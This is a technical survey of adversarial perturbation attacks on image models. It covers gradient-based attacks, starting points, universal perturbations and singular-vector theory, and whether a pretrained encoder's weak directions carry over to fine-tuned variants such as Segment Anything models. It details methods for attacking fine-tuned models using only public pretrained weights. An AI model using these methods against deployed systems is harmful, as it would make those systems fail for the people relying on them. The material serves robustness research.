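# Starting adversarial attacks from a pretrained model's weaknesses, and whether those weaknesses survive fine-tuning

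## Adversarial perturbations, starting points and fine-tuning

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model fail. In an image, it may shift every pixel by only a few brightness levels out of 255, which a person wouldn't notice, and still cause the model to misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with ordinary noise added, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation.

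Most attacks build the perturbation step by step, usually starting from no change or random noise. Some recent methods instead learn the starting perturbation from a public pretrained model, which other people then fine-tune (train further) for their own tasks. The attacker hopes that this starting point captures weaknesses shared by every fine-tuned variant. The approach helps only if those weaknesses survive fine-tuning and starting from them works better than starting from noise, two claims that need separate experiments.

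### The budget and the update

The budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the usual definition, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a changed input $x'$ is adversarial if it is within $\epsilon$ of the original $x$ and the model misclassifies it. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 10 lets the attacker change every pixel at once by up to 10 levels. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real attackers poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails within such a tight limit will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

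Within the budget the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases a loss $L$, a number measuring how wrong the model's output is. The gradient of $L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The oldest fast method takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in that direction. Kurakin and colleagues repeated it with a smaller step $\alpha$:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\left\{\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta_t)\right)\right\}$$

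At each step, the attacker computes the gradient, keeps only its sign for each pixel, moves the pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction, and clips any total change that exceeds the budget. With a budget of 10 and $\alpha = 2$, a pixel already changed by +9 would go to +11, and clipping returns it to +10. A second clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. This is the basic iterative method, also known as projected gradient descent.

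A pretrained model often doesn't predict labels. It may be only an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The attacker then uses a loss that measures how far the perturbation moves those features. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) maximises the distance between the features of the clean and perturbed images. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) minimises the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction.

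### White-box and transfer attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but can query the victim many times and infer a perturbation direction from its outputs. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have, and hope that it transfers to the victim.

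Adversarial images made for one model can also fool another, though less often. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked the image classifier Inception v3 with a single gradient step and a perturbation budget of 16, and it misclassified 69.6% of the resulting images. Another classifier, Inception ResNet v2, misclassified 38.0% of the same images, compared with 19.6% of clean images.

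Optimizing an attack further against the surrogate does not reliably improve transfer. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative attacks do more damage than single-step ones in the white-box setting but transfer at lower rates. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) suggests that this happens because iterative attacks get trapped in poor local maxima, where the surrogate's loss peaks but another model's does not. It proposes carrying over part of the earlier gradients at each step to steady the attack's direction. Xia and colleagues build on this momentum attack.

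### Zero starts, random starts and restarts

Kurakin and colleagues used a zero start, beginning from the clean image so that $\delta_0 = 0$. A random start typically draws each pixel's initial perturbation uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, and carries no information about the model or the image. A restart runs the whole attack again from fresh noise, and the attacker keeps the most damaging result. Zero and random starts differ only slightly in code. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the initial noise as a yes-or-no setting.

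Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attack starting from the unperturbed image can miss many of a model's errors. They tested a version of Inception v3 trained on single-step adversarial examples as a defence. Its loss surface curved sharply near each image, so the gradient at the clean image pointed in a poor direction. A single gradient step from there produced an error rate of 26.6%. Spending half the perturbation budget on a random step and the other half on a gradient step raised the rate to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for two gradient steps without the random one. For the undefended model, adding the random step raised the error rate less, from 69.6% to 80.0%. But the random step also made the perturbations transfer less well to other models.

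There is another reason to start from a nonzero perturbation when the attack maximizes the distance between clean and perturbed features. At $\delta = 0$ the features are identical, so the distance is at its minimum and, if it is smooth, its gradient is zero. A gradient-based attack that starts there cannot move.

Which random start the attacker draws matters very little, according to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal. On a defended model for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy under a 40-step attack was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with the best of 20.

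Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found models for which the attack's starting point matters a great deal. They tested two defences that penalise a network's raw output scores during training. The defended MNIST models kept 29.1% and 39.0% accuracy when the attack used one start, but only 4.1% and 5.0% when it used 10,000 restarts. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to a successful attack. The undefended model's accuracy was 0% in both cases.

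How much a good starting point helps depends on the model under attack. Against an undefended model in the white-box setting, a better one may add nothing. Any benefit would then have to come in harder cases, where the attack must transfer to another model, has few steps, or faces a loss surface with many local maxima.

Restarts were not yet standard in 2019, according to *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), which reports a case where they mattered more than extra steps. Lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered one model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a subset of the test images. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) explains that restarts help by exploring more of the input space, especially around models trained to resist attack. By late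 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) described projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack and attributed part of its strength to random starts. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) checked its results with three random starts per input, which raised attack success but did not change the comparison between models.

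*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that random starts slow the search for adversarial examples because they ignore the model. Its supporting measurements concern random directions in the model's output space, not noise added to pixels. They make it plausible that a learned start would help, but they do not test one.

### How far the steps can carry a pixel

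Part of the starting point's influence comes from how far a short attack can move each pixel. With a budget of 10 and a step of 2, the values Xia and colleagues use, a pixel that starts at −10 needs ten steps to reach +10, and four steps take it only to −2. If a learned start puts every pixel at one bound or the other, a four-step attack cannot change the sign of any pixel, and the final perturbation is largely the start itself. Under uniform noise, only the fifth of pixels that start more than 8 from zero cannot change sign in four steps.

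The ten steps that Xia and colleagues run are just enough to overwrite a pixel's starting perturbation completely, and only if the gradient moves the pixel in the same direction at every step. One step in the opposite direction partway through leaves the pixel at +6 instead of +10.

Common settings differ in how far an attack can move a pixel from its starting point. Kurakin and colleagues moved one level per step and chose the number of steps so that a pixel could get from the clean image to the edge of the budget. For a budget of 16 they used 20 steps, but crossing from one bound to the other would take 32. Mądry and colleagues trained their model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against an attack that took seven steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8, which covers 14 of the 16 levels between the bounds. In both cases, a pixel that starts at one bound cannot reach the other,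 so the attack cannot fully undo such a start.

The starting point matters even when an attack has more than enough steps to cross the whole perturbation budget, because the start determines which local maximum the attack climbs toward. In the strongest attack that Mosbach and colleagues ran on MNIST, a pixel could cross the budget in four of the 200 steps, yet restarts still cut accuracy from 29.1% to 4.1%.

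### Universal perturbations

The update above produces a different perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single one that makes a model fail on most images. Xia and colleagues write the goal as maximising the share of inputs whose loss exceeds a set threshold. Zheng and colleagues say attackers often compute a universal perturbation by accumulating perturbations over many samples.

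A perturbation tailored to one image is generally stronger than a universal one, but an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance, without seeing the image to be attacked. The attacker can then add it to images unchanged or refine it for a few steps on each image. The universal meta-initialisation of Xia and colleagues is a starting point for this kind of refinement.

### What fine-tuning changes

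Fine-tuning begins from the pretrained weights and trains on new data. How much of the old model remains depends on the method.

| Form | What training changes | What stays unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| New head on a frozen encoder | A new output layer | All encoder weights, and therefore all features |
| Adapters | Small added modules, usually with a new head | The original encoder weights, but not the features |
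| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | Thin matrices whose product adds to a layer's weights, usually with a new head | The original weight matrices, but not the sum the layer uses |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | No weight is held fixed |

When the encoder is frozen during fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model computes exactly the same features as the pretrained model, so a perturbation that shifts the features in one shifts them equally in the other. Whether the attack still works depends only on whether that shift changes the new head's output.

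Adapters and low-rank updates keep the old weights but change what the network computes. AdaptFormer, the adapter method Zheng and colleagues test, attaches its modules in parallel to the fully connected layers. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. Zheng and colleagues describe its use on the attention blocks, the layers that mix information between parts of the image. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-4 update trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Training so few numbers limits the form of the change but does not by itself make the change in the features small.

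Real variants mix these forms of fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues attack image-segmentation models whose encoders were tuned with LoRA or adapters and whose decoders, which produce the final mask, were retrained in full.

### The attacker's position

Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who tests a defence to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Here the attacker wants to make a fine-tuned variant fail in any way, and can perturb the input within the budget. The attacker's knowledge is unusual in that it includes the full pretrained model, which its developer published, but not the fine-tuning data or the fine-tuned weights. The attacker therefore tries to maximise the variant's loss on $x+\delta$ while computing $\delta$ from the pretrained model and $x$ alone.

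That places the attacker between the white-box case and the usual transfer attack. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that a transfer attacker's surrogate was trained on the same data as the victim. Here, the surrogate was trained on different data, often for a different task, but the victim was fine-tuned directly from it.

"No downstream data" here means that the attacker cannot see the fine-tuning set. Xia and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both still let the attacker see the image to be perturbed. An attacker who cannot see that image either can only use a universal perturbation.

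Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume an attacker who knows everything about the system, not only the pretrained model. A defense that withstands that attacker also withstands weaker ones, but the reverse need not hold. A successful attack that uses only the pretrained model is therefore a serious result, while a failed one is only weak evidence that the fine-tuned variant is safe.

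### Two claims and the experiments they need

The survival claim is that a pretrained model's weaknesses remain in its fine-tuned variants. The advantage claim is that an attack starting from those weaknesses does better than one starting from noise. Either claim can be true without the other. If the weaknesses survive but a ten-step attack from noise finds them just as well, a learned start adds nothing. A learned start may also help for reasons unrelated to inheritance, such as exploiting something common to most image models.

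To test whether weaknesses survive fine-tuning, an experimenter computes perturbations on the pretrained model, applies them to fine-tuned variants that were not used to compute them, and compares the damage with that of equally large noise. Unrelated models also have weaknesses in common, so the experimenter needs a second control, a surrogate that shares no weights with the victim. Only damage beyond what this surrogate's perturbations cause is evidence of inheritance. For example, the defended CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. A seven-step attack reduced its accuracy to 50.0% when computed on the model itself, and to 64.2% when computed on a copy trained independently from new initial weights. More than half the damage therefore required no shared weights, though the copy had the same architecture and training data.

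Testing whether a learned start gives an advantage requires a comparison in which only the start differs, with the surrogate, victims, images, loss, budget, step size and number of steps held fixed. Results for random starts should be averaged over several draws. The random-start attack should also get restarts, because learning a start takes computation that the attacker could have used for them. Tramèr and colleagues found that a random step can hurt transfer, so the comparison should include a zero start wherever the loss permits one. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison with different numbers of steps, because an advantage at four steps may vanish at ten.

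The size of the starting perturbation is a less obvious confounder. Uniform noise moves a pixel by half the budget on average, while a learned start may sit at the bounds. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that a random start reduces the expected size of a one-step perturbation, and *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* raises the possibility that larger perturbations transfer better. A learned start could therefore outperform a random one just because it is larger. Comparing the learned start with noise that has the same per-pixel magnitudes but random signs would control for size.

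## Theory of why weaknesses can survive fine-tuning

An encoder is a non-linear function of the image, but close to any one image it behaves almost like a linear one. If $g(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, a small perturbation $\delta$ moves them by approximately

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)\approx J\delta$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is a matrix that holds the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel. The survival claim then becomes a question about matrices. If fine-tuning changes $J$ a little, do the perturbations that had the largest effect before still have a large effect afterwards?

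### Weak directions as singular vectors

A matrix stretches some input directions more than others. Its singular value decomposition gives perpendicular unit vectors $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ (the right singular vectors) and the factors $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots$ by which the matrix stretches them (the singular values). A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ along $v_1$ moves the features by $\epsilon\sigma_1$, and no other perturbation of that length moves them further. The encoder's weak directions are therefore the right singular vectors of $J$ with the largest singular values.

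Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, reach the same result for attacks on a model's output. For small budgets, the best perturbation is the top singular vector of the Jacobian, with each output weighted according to the loss. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, study networks of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. The linear formula is exact for these networks until the perturbation switches a unit on or off. In their experiments, adversarial perturbations lined up with the dominant singular vectors.

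The usual way to find $v_1$ is the power method. It starts from a random $\delta$, computes $J^{\top}J\delta$, rescales the result and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so the component along $v_1$ soon outgrows the rest. The product $J^{\top}J\delta$ is also the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|J\delta\|^2$, half the squared distance that the features move, so an attack that maximises feature distance is close to the power method. Roth and colleagues show that the two coincide in the limit of very large steps, where each new gradient replaces the old perturbation instead of adding to it.

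### Universal perturbations from singular vectors

$J$ differs from image to image, so $v_1$ does too. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one direction that works on many images. They took the Jacobian of a hidden layer at each of 64 images, stacked the 64 matrices on top of each other, and searched for the perturbation with the largest effect on the whole stack:

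$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{j}\|J(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p = L$$

Setting $p=q=2$ gives the ordinary singular vector. They set $p=\infty$, which limits the change to each pixel, and $q=10$, which gives a smooth substitute for the largest change to any one feature. The stacked matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store, so they computed only its products with vectors, which deep-learning software can do without building the matrix. With a per-pixel limit, each round of their power method keeps only the sign of each pixel's value, so the result puts essentially every pixel at one bound or the other, a start that a short attack cannot undo.

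They tested the perturbations on 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a budget of 10, and counted the share of images whose predicted label changed.

| Tested on | Computed on VGG-16 | Computed on VGG-19 | Computed on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 60% | 39% |
| VGG-19 | 48% | 60% | 38% |
| ResNet50 | 41% | 47% | 44% |

The method needed only 16 images to reach a rate of 56% on VGG-19. In the same comparison, the earlier algorithm from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reached roughly 20% with 128 images, by repeatedly looking for the worst direction towards the decision boundary. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) later gave a theorem to explain why heuristics of this kind succeed.

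A pretrained model's top direction may work on a fine-tuned variant for reasons unrelated to their shared weights. VGG-19's perturbation changed more of ResNet50's labels than ResNet50's own perturbation did, even though ResNet50 has a different architecture and inherited nothing from VGG-19. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all these networks learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disrupts all of them.

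How far an attack moved the features also poorly predicted how often it changed the label. One layer of VGG-19 had a top singular value of 1,275 and a label-change rate of 33%, while an earlier layer had a value of 785 and a rate of 60%. Differences in scale between layers may explain part of this, but a large movement in the features still can't be assumed to mean a successful attack.

### Fine-tuning as a change to the Jacobian

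Let the fine-tuned encoder's Jacobian be $J+E$, where $E$ is the change that fine-tuning makes. By Wedin's extension of the Davis–Kahan theorem to singular vectors, the top direction turns little when $E$ is small compared with the gap between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. If the two leading directions have nearly equal effects, even a small change can alter which one has the larger effect.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that needs only the gap in the original matrix. In the simple case of a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, the angle $\theta$ between the old and new top directions satisfies

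$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\|E\|}{\sigma_1-\sigma_2}$$

where $\|E\|$ is the most that $E$ can stretch a unit vector. Jacobians are rarely symmetric. For a general matrix the bound becomes $2(2\sigma_1+\|E\|)\|E\|/(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)$, which is looser but depends on the gap in the same way.

Two small, invented matrices illustrate this. Both undergo the same change, $E=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, which mixes the two directions and has $\|E\|=1$.

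| | $J=\mathrm{diag}(10,2)$ | $J=\mathrm{diag}(3,2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between singular values | 8 | 1 |
| Turn of the top direction | 7° | 32° |
| Largest turn the symmetric bound allows | 14.5° | no limit |
| Effect of the old top direction, as a share of the new maximum | 99% | 87% |
| Root-mean-square effect of a random direction, as a share of the new maximum | 72% | 76% |

In the first case, $J+E=\begin{pmatrix}10&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, and the top direction turns by the angle $\theta$ given by $\tan 2\theta = 2/(10-2)$. The old top direction, $(1,0)$, now moves the features by $(10,1)$, a distance of 10.05, while the best direction moves them by 10.12. In the second case, the top direction turns by 30° and the theorem gives no guarantee, but the old direction still has 87% of the maximal effect.

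The theorem covers every possible $E$, including the most harmful. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) notes that the worst case arises only when the change interacts with the matrix in a special way. For $J=\mathrm{diag}(10,2)$, the $E$ used here turns the top direction almost as far as any change of its size could. The change $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ is just as large, but it widens the gap and does not turn the top direction at all.

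For an attacker, the angle matters less than the effect that the old direction retains, and a bound on that effect needs no gap. Since $\|Jv_1\|=\sigma_1$, the old direction still moves the features by at least $\sigma_1-\|E\|$. No direction can now move them by more than $\sigma_1+\|E\|$. The old direction therefore keeps at least

$$\frac{\sigma_1-\|E\|}{\sigma_1+\|E\|}$$

of the maximal effect, which comes to 82% and 50% in the two examples. The same argument works with a per-pixel budget, provided one measures $J$ and $E$ by the most they can do to a perturbation within that budget.

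A weakness can survive almost completely even when the top direction turns a lot. If $J=\mathrm{diag}(3,2)$ and $E=\mathrm{diag}(-0.6,0.6)$, then $J+E=\mathrm{diag}(2.4,2.6)$. The top direction has turned by 90 degrees, yet the old one has 92% of the new maximal effect. Survival depends on $E$ being small compared with $\sigma_1$.

### Random directions and random starts

In two dimensions a random direction does well, because on average half its squared length lies along the top direction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 dimensions. The root-mean-square effect of a random unit direction, as a share of the maximum, is

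$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{n\,\sigma_1^2}}$$

for $n$ input dimensions. If all the added dimensions have no effect on the features, the random direction's share falls from 72% and 76% to about 0.3% in both examples, while the old top direction still keeps 99% and 87%. Real encoders respond to many more than two directions. With 1,000 directions as sensitive as the top one, the random share would be about 8%.

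This is a strong argument for using a weak direction over plain noise of the same length, but a much weaker one for a learned start over a random start, because an attack that starts from noise then follows the gradient. The wide gap that protects the old direction from fine-tuning also lets an attack from a random start reach the new direction quickly. In the first two-dimensional example, one step of the power method moves a start from 45 degrees away from the new top direction to within 2 degrees, while the learned start begins 7 degrees away. In the second example, one step from 45 degrees ends about 8 degrees away, while the learned start begins 32 degrees away.

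A random start takes more steps to catch up in high dimension. Suppose that 1,000 other directions each have two-thirds of the top direction's effect, and that the rest have none. A random start then has about 40% of its squared length along the top direction after four steps of the power method, and about 77% after five. The old direction in the second example begins with 72%. On these invented numbers, a learned start saves about five steps, and a ten-step attack from noise would catch up. Real attacks add small signed steps within a budget, so the exact saving does not apply to them, but they should still follow the linear theory's prediction that a learned start helps most when the attacker can take only a few steps.

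### How far fine-tuning changes the weights

All of this depends on how large $E$ is. Several groups have measured the effect of fine-tuning on weight matrices, which bears on the question indirectly. Roth and colleagues write the Jacobian of a ReLU network as a product,

$$J = W^{L}\,\Phi^{L-1}\,W^{L-1}\cdots\Phi^{1}\,W^{1}$$

where each $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and each $\Phi$ records which units are on for the image in question. Small changes in many layers can add up in the product, and fine-tuning can also switch units on or off. Stable weight matrices thus make a small $E$ more plausible without establishing it.

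In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable measurements. They compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning in vision and language models. The leading vectors stayed closely aligned, especially in layers near the input. This was mainly because the updates were small compared with the pretrained weights. Where the vectors stayed aligned despite large updates, the updates pointed along existing directions. The vectors changed substantially when the models were fine-tuned on random labels, so the stability depends on the new task having something in common with the pretraining task.

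These results fit well with Khrulkov and Oseledets's finding that layers near the input tended to give better universal perturbations than layers near the output. If both findings hold for the same encoder, its most useful weaknesses come from the layers that fine-tuning changes least.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, report the opposite. After full fine-tuning of the language model LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions, the top singular vectors of its weight matrices were nearly perpendicular to the pretrained ones, while the lower-ranking vectors hardly changed. They compared vectors of the same rank, the first with the first and so on, so two vectors that had only swapped ranks would each appear to have turned 90 degrees. But the 2026 study also compared vectors by rank and still found them aligned, so the method alone does not explain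 the disagreement.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, avoided the ordering problem by comparing each of the ten leading fine-tuned vectors with every pretrained vector. Almost every leading vector had a close match after full fine-tuning of LLaMA2-7B and a smaller language model, RoBERTa, but many had none after low-rank updates. They call the unmatched vectors "intruder dimensions" and found them in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. Low-rank fine-tuning introduced more new leading directions than full fine-tuning, although it trains far fewer parameters.

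On balance, the evidence suggests that the leading directions remain stable after full fine-tuning, with one clear exception. The evidence for stability is weaker for low-rank updates. An intruder adds a new direction that may outrank the old ones but does not erase them, so a perturbation along an old direction can still work even when it is no longer the best.

### From similar Jacobians to transfer

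If shared weak directions explain transfer, the same perturbations should fool two models with similar Jacobians. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested this on MNIST by training 16 pairs of small networks, eight with parallel Jacobians and eight with perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. Because the experiment controlled the alignment, it is good evidence that alignment causes transfer, at least in small networks. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) also found that the size and cosine similarity of two models' Jacobians reliably predict transfer.

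But a pretrained encoder and its variant usually have different outputs. Liang and colleagues therefore measure how well an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) can turn one model's Jacobian into the other's. They prove that the remaining mismatch is exactly related to how well attacks transfer, if one counts attacks along all the singular vectors, not just the top one. A linear head on a frozen encoder is an affine map of the encoder's features, so for that kind of variant an affine map can turn the encoder's Jacobian into the variant's exactly, though not necessarily the reverse.

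A language experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that sharing a pretrained model is not enough for an attack on one fine-tuned model to work well on another. They fine-tuned five classifiers from BERT, a pretrained language model, attacked the one trained on IMDB film reviews, and tested the same adversarial texts on the other four. Compared with an attack made for each victim, the texts did 74% as much damage to another film-review model, 56% to a model trained on Yelp reviews, 30% to one trained on the AG dataset, and under 3% to one trained on the Fake dataset. Because the texts were made by attacking the IMDB classifier and not BERT itself, they may have exploited weaknesses particular to film reviews.

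### A bound for a linear head on a fixed encoder

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a result that needs no linear approximation of the encoder. They consider a model $f(x)=Wg(x)$, a linear head $W$ on a representation $g$. Their central quantity is the adversarial sensitivity score, the average over $n$ images of the furthest that a perturbation within the budget can move the features:

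$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

In the linear approximation with a Euclidean budget, $S$ is the average of $\epsilon\sigma_1$. Anyone with the encoder and some unlabelled images can estimate $S$ before choosing a downstream task.

The proof is short. If the features move by $\Delta$, the head's $i$-th output changes by $W_i\Delta$, which cannot exceed the length of the row $W_i$ times the length of $\Delta$. The loss must be Lipschitz, meaning that it can change by at most a constant $C$ times the change in the outputs. Combining the two steps gives

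$$\text{average increase in loss under attack} \;\le\; C\cdot\max_i\|W_i\|_2\cdot S$$

For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, $C=2$. Nern and colleagues extend the bound from these images to the whole distribution they come from by also assuming that the images are independent samples and that the loss never exceeds some constant $C_2$. The bound then gains a term, $C_2\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$, and holds with probability at least $1-\rho$. It does not depend on how the encoder was trained.

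A second theorem concerns single images. A perturbation cannot change the predicted class $y$ if it moves the features by no more than

$$\min_{j\ne y}\frac{|f(x)_y-f(x)_j|}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

which is the image's margin over the nearest rival class, measured in feature space.

To check both theorems, Nern and colleagues trained linear heads on two encoders that other researchers had trained to resist attack. The middle column below gives the observed increase in loss divided by $2\max_i\|W_i\|$, which must stay below the sensitivity score if the first theorem holds.

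| Pretraining and downstream data | Sensitivity score | Scaled increase in loss | Accuracy, clean and attacked | Images that meet the margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 70.9%, 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, then Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.09 | 84%, 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, then Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.08 | 78.5%, 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.11 | 92%, 16% | 0.1% |
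| ImageNet, then Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 2.33 | 87%, 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, then Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.05 | 91.2%, 85.3% | 56.2% |

Both theorems held in every case, and every image that met the margin condition withstood the attack. The first bound is loose, at 12 to 55 times the observed increase, but the ranking within each encoder is still informative. The ImageNet encoder's features moved much further on the small, enlarged images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST than on Intel's photographs, and its accuracy under attack collapsed only on those two datasets.

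A low score guarantees that a variant with a modest head inherits some robustness, but a high score only allows for damage and doesn't prove that any will occur. The theorem therefore cannot establish that weaknesses survive fine-tuning. It also covers only the worst perturbation for each model, so it doesn't show whether a particular perturbation computed on the encoder will harm the variant.

### Where the arguments stop

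A large shift in the features may not change the head's output. For example, if $J=\mathrm{diag}(10,2)$ as before, the encoder is frozen so that $E=0$, and the head uses only the second feature, then the top weak direction moves the features as far as before but has no effect on the output. In a more realistic case, a ten-class linear head on 768 features predicts the class with the highest score, and the differences between the ten scores depend on at most nine directions in feature space. A shift in a random direction would have only about 11% of its length along those nine. Adversarial shifts may have a larger share there, since pretraining and downstream tasks often use the same features, but neither the singular-vector account nor the bound guarantees this. The bound also doesn't cover non-linear heads, such as the decoder of a segmentation model.

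The bound's main assumption fails under full fine-tuning, because the score is computed on the pretrained encoder, which fine-tuning then changes. Nern and colleagues found that this score did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, fully fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder raised the score from 0.98 to 8.93, and accuracy under attack was 3.9%, compared with 42.2% when only a linear head was trained. With the ImageNet encoder and Fashion-MNIST, the score fell from 53.2 to 9.0 and accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 63.5%. Fine-tuning can therefore create weaknesses as well as remove them. Each of these attacks targeted the final model, so the figures don't measure how many of the old weak directions remained. For full models, Xia and colleagues instead offer a proposition about how far the fine-tuned model's gradients deviate from the pretrained model's, but experiments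 are needed to determine how much of the weakness survives each type of fine-tuning.

The linear formula becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the input gradients of many surrogate and victim pairs during an iterative attack, and found that they could become increasingly different after the first few steps. Long optimisation on a pretrained model may therefore move a perturbation away from the weaknesses its variants share. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) ran a regression on accuracy after transferred attacks and found that curvature, which a linear formula leaves out, was a highly significant predictor alongside gradient similarity. A direction can still be useful when the perturbation is too large for the linear approximation to be accurate. Khrulkov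 and Oseledets computed their singular vectors from the Jacobian at the clean images, scaled them up to the full budget of 10, and changed between 44% and 60% of the labels on the networks used to compute them.

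## Universal meta-initialisation and the Segment Anything experiments

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a public model that outlines objects in a picture. It has an image encoder, a small prompt encoder for user input such as a point or a box, and a small decoder that combines the features from both into a mask marking the object's pixels. The image encoder comes in three sizes, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H from smallest to largest, all trained on a collection of photographs named SA-1B. People who adapt SAM to a new task usually fine-tune the image encoder and train the prompt encoder and decoder from scratch, so an attacker who wants to exploit inherited weaknesses has to look for them in the image encoder.

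Xia and colleagues learned a starting perturbation from this encoder, which they call a universal meta-initialisation, and tested it on three fine-tuned variants. *Meta Adversarial Perturbations* had already described a meta-learned start that causes most natural images to be misclassified after a single gradient step. Xia and colleagues went further by trying to transfer such a start to models that the attacker has never seen.

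### Two objectives for one start

The start $\delta$ has to do two jobs. It should work as a universal perturbation, moving the encoder's features by more than a set threshold $\lambda$ on as many images as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\,L(g(x),\,g(x+\delta))>\lambda\,\big]$$

Here $g$ is the pretrained encoder, $D$ a large set of natural images and $L$ a distance between features. The start should also adapt quickly. If $U^t(\delta)$ stands for the perturbation that results from running $t$ attack steps on one image from $\delta$, the attacker would like those few steps to do as much damage as possible to a fine-tuned variant:

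$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\tau}\big[\,L_\tau\big(f_\tau(x),\,f_\tau(x+U^t(\delta))\big)\,\big]$$

The attacker can't compute this, because the variant $f_\tau$ and its images $D_\tau$ are private. Xia and colleagues therefore substitute the pretrained encoder for the variant and natural images for the private ones, reasoning that the pretrained model roughly represents the average of its variants.

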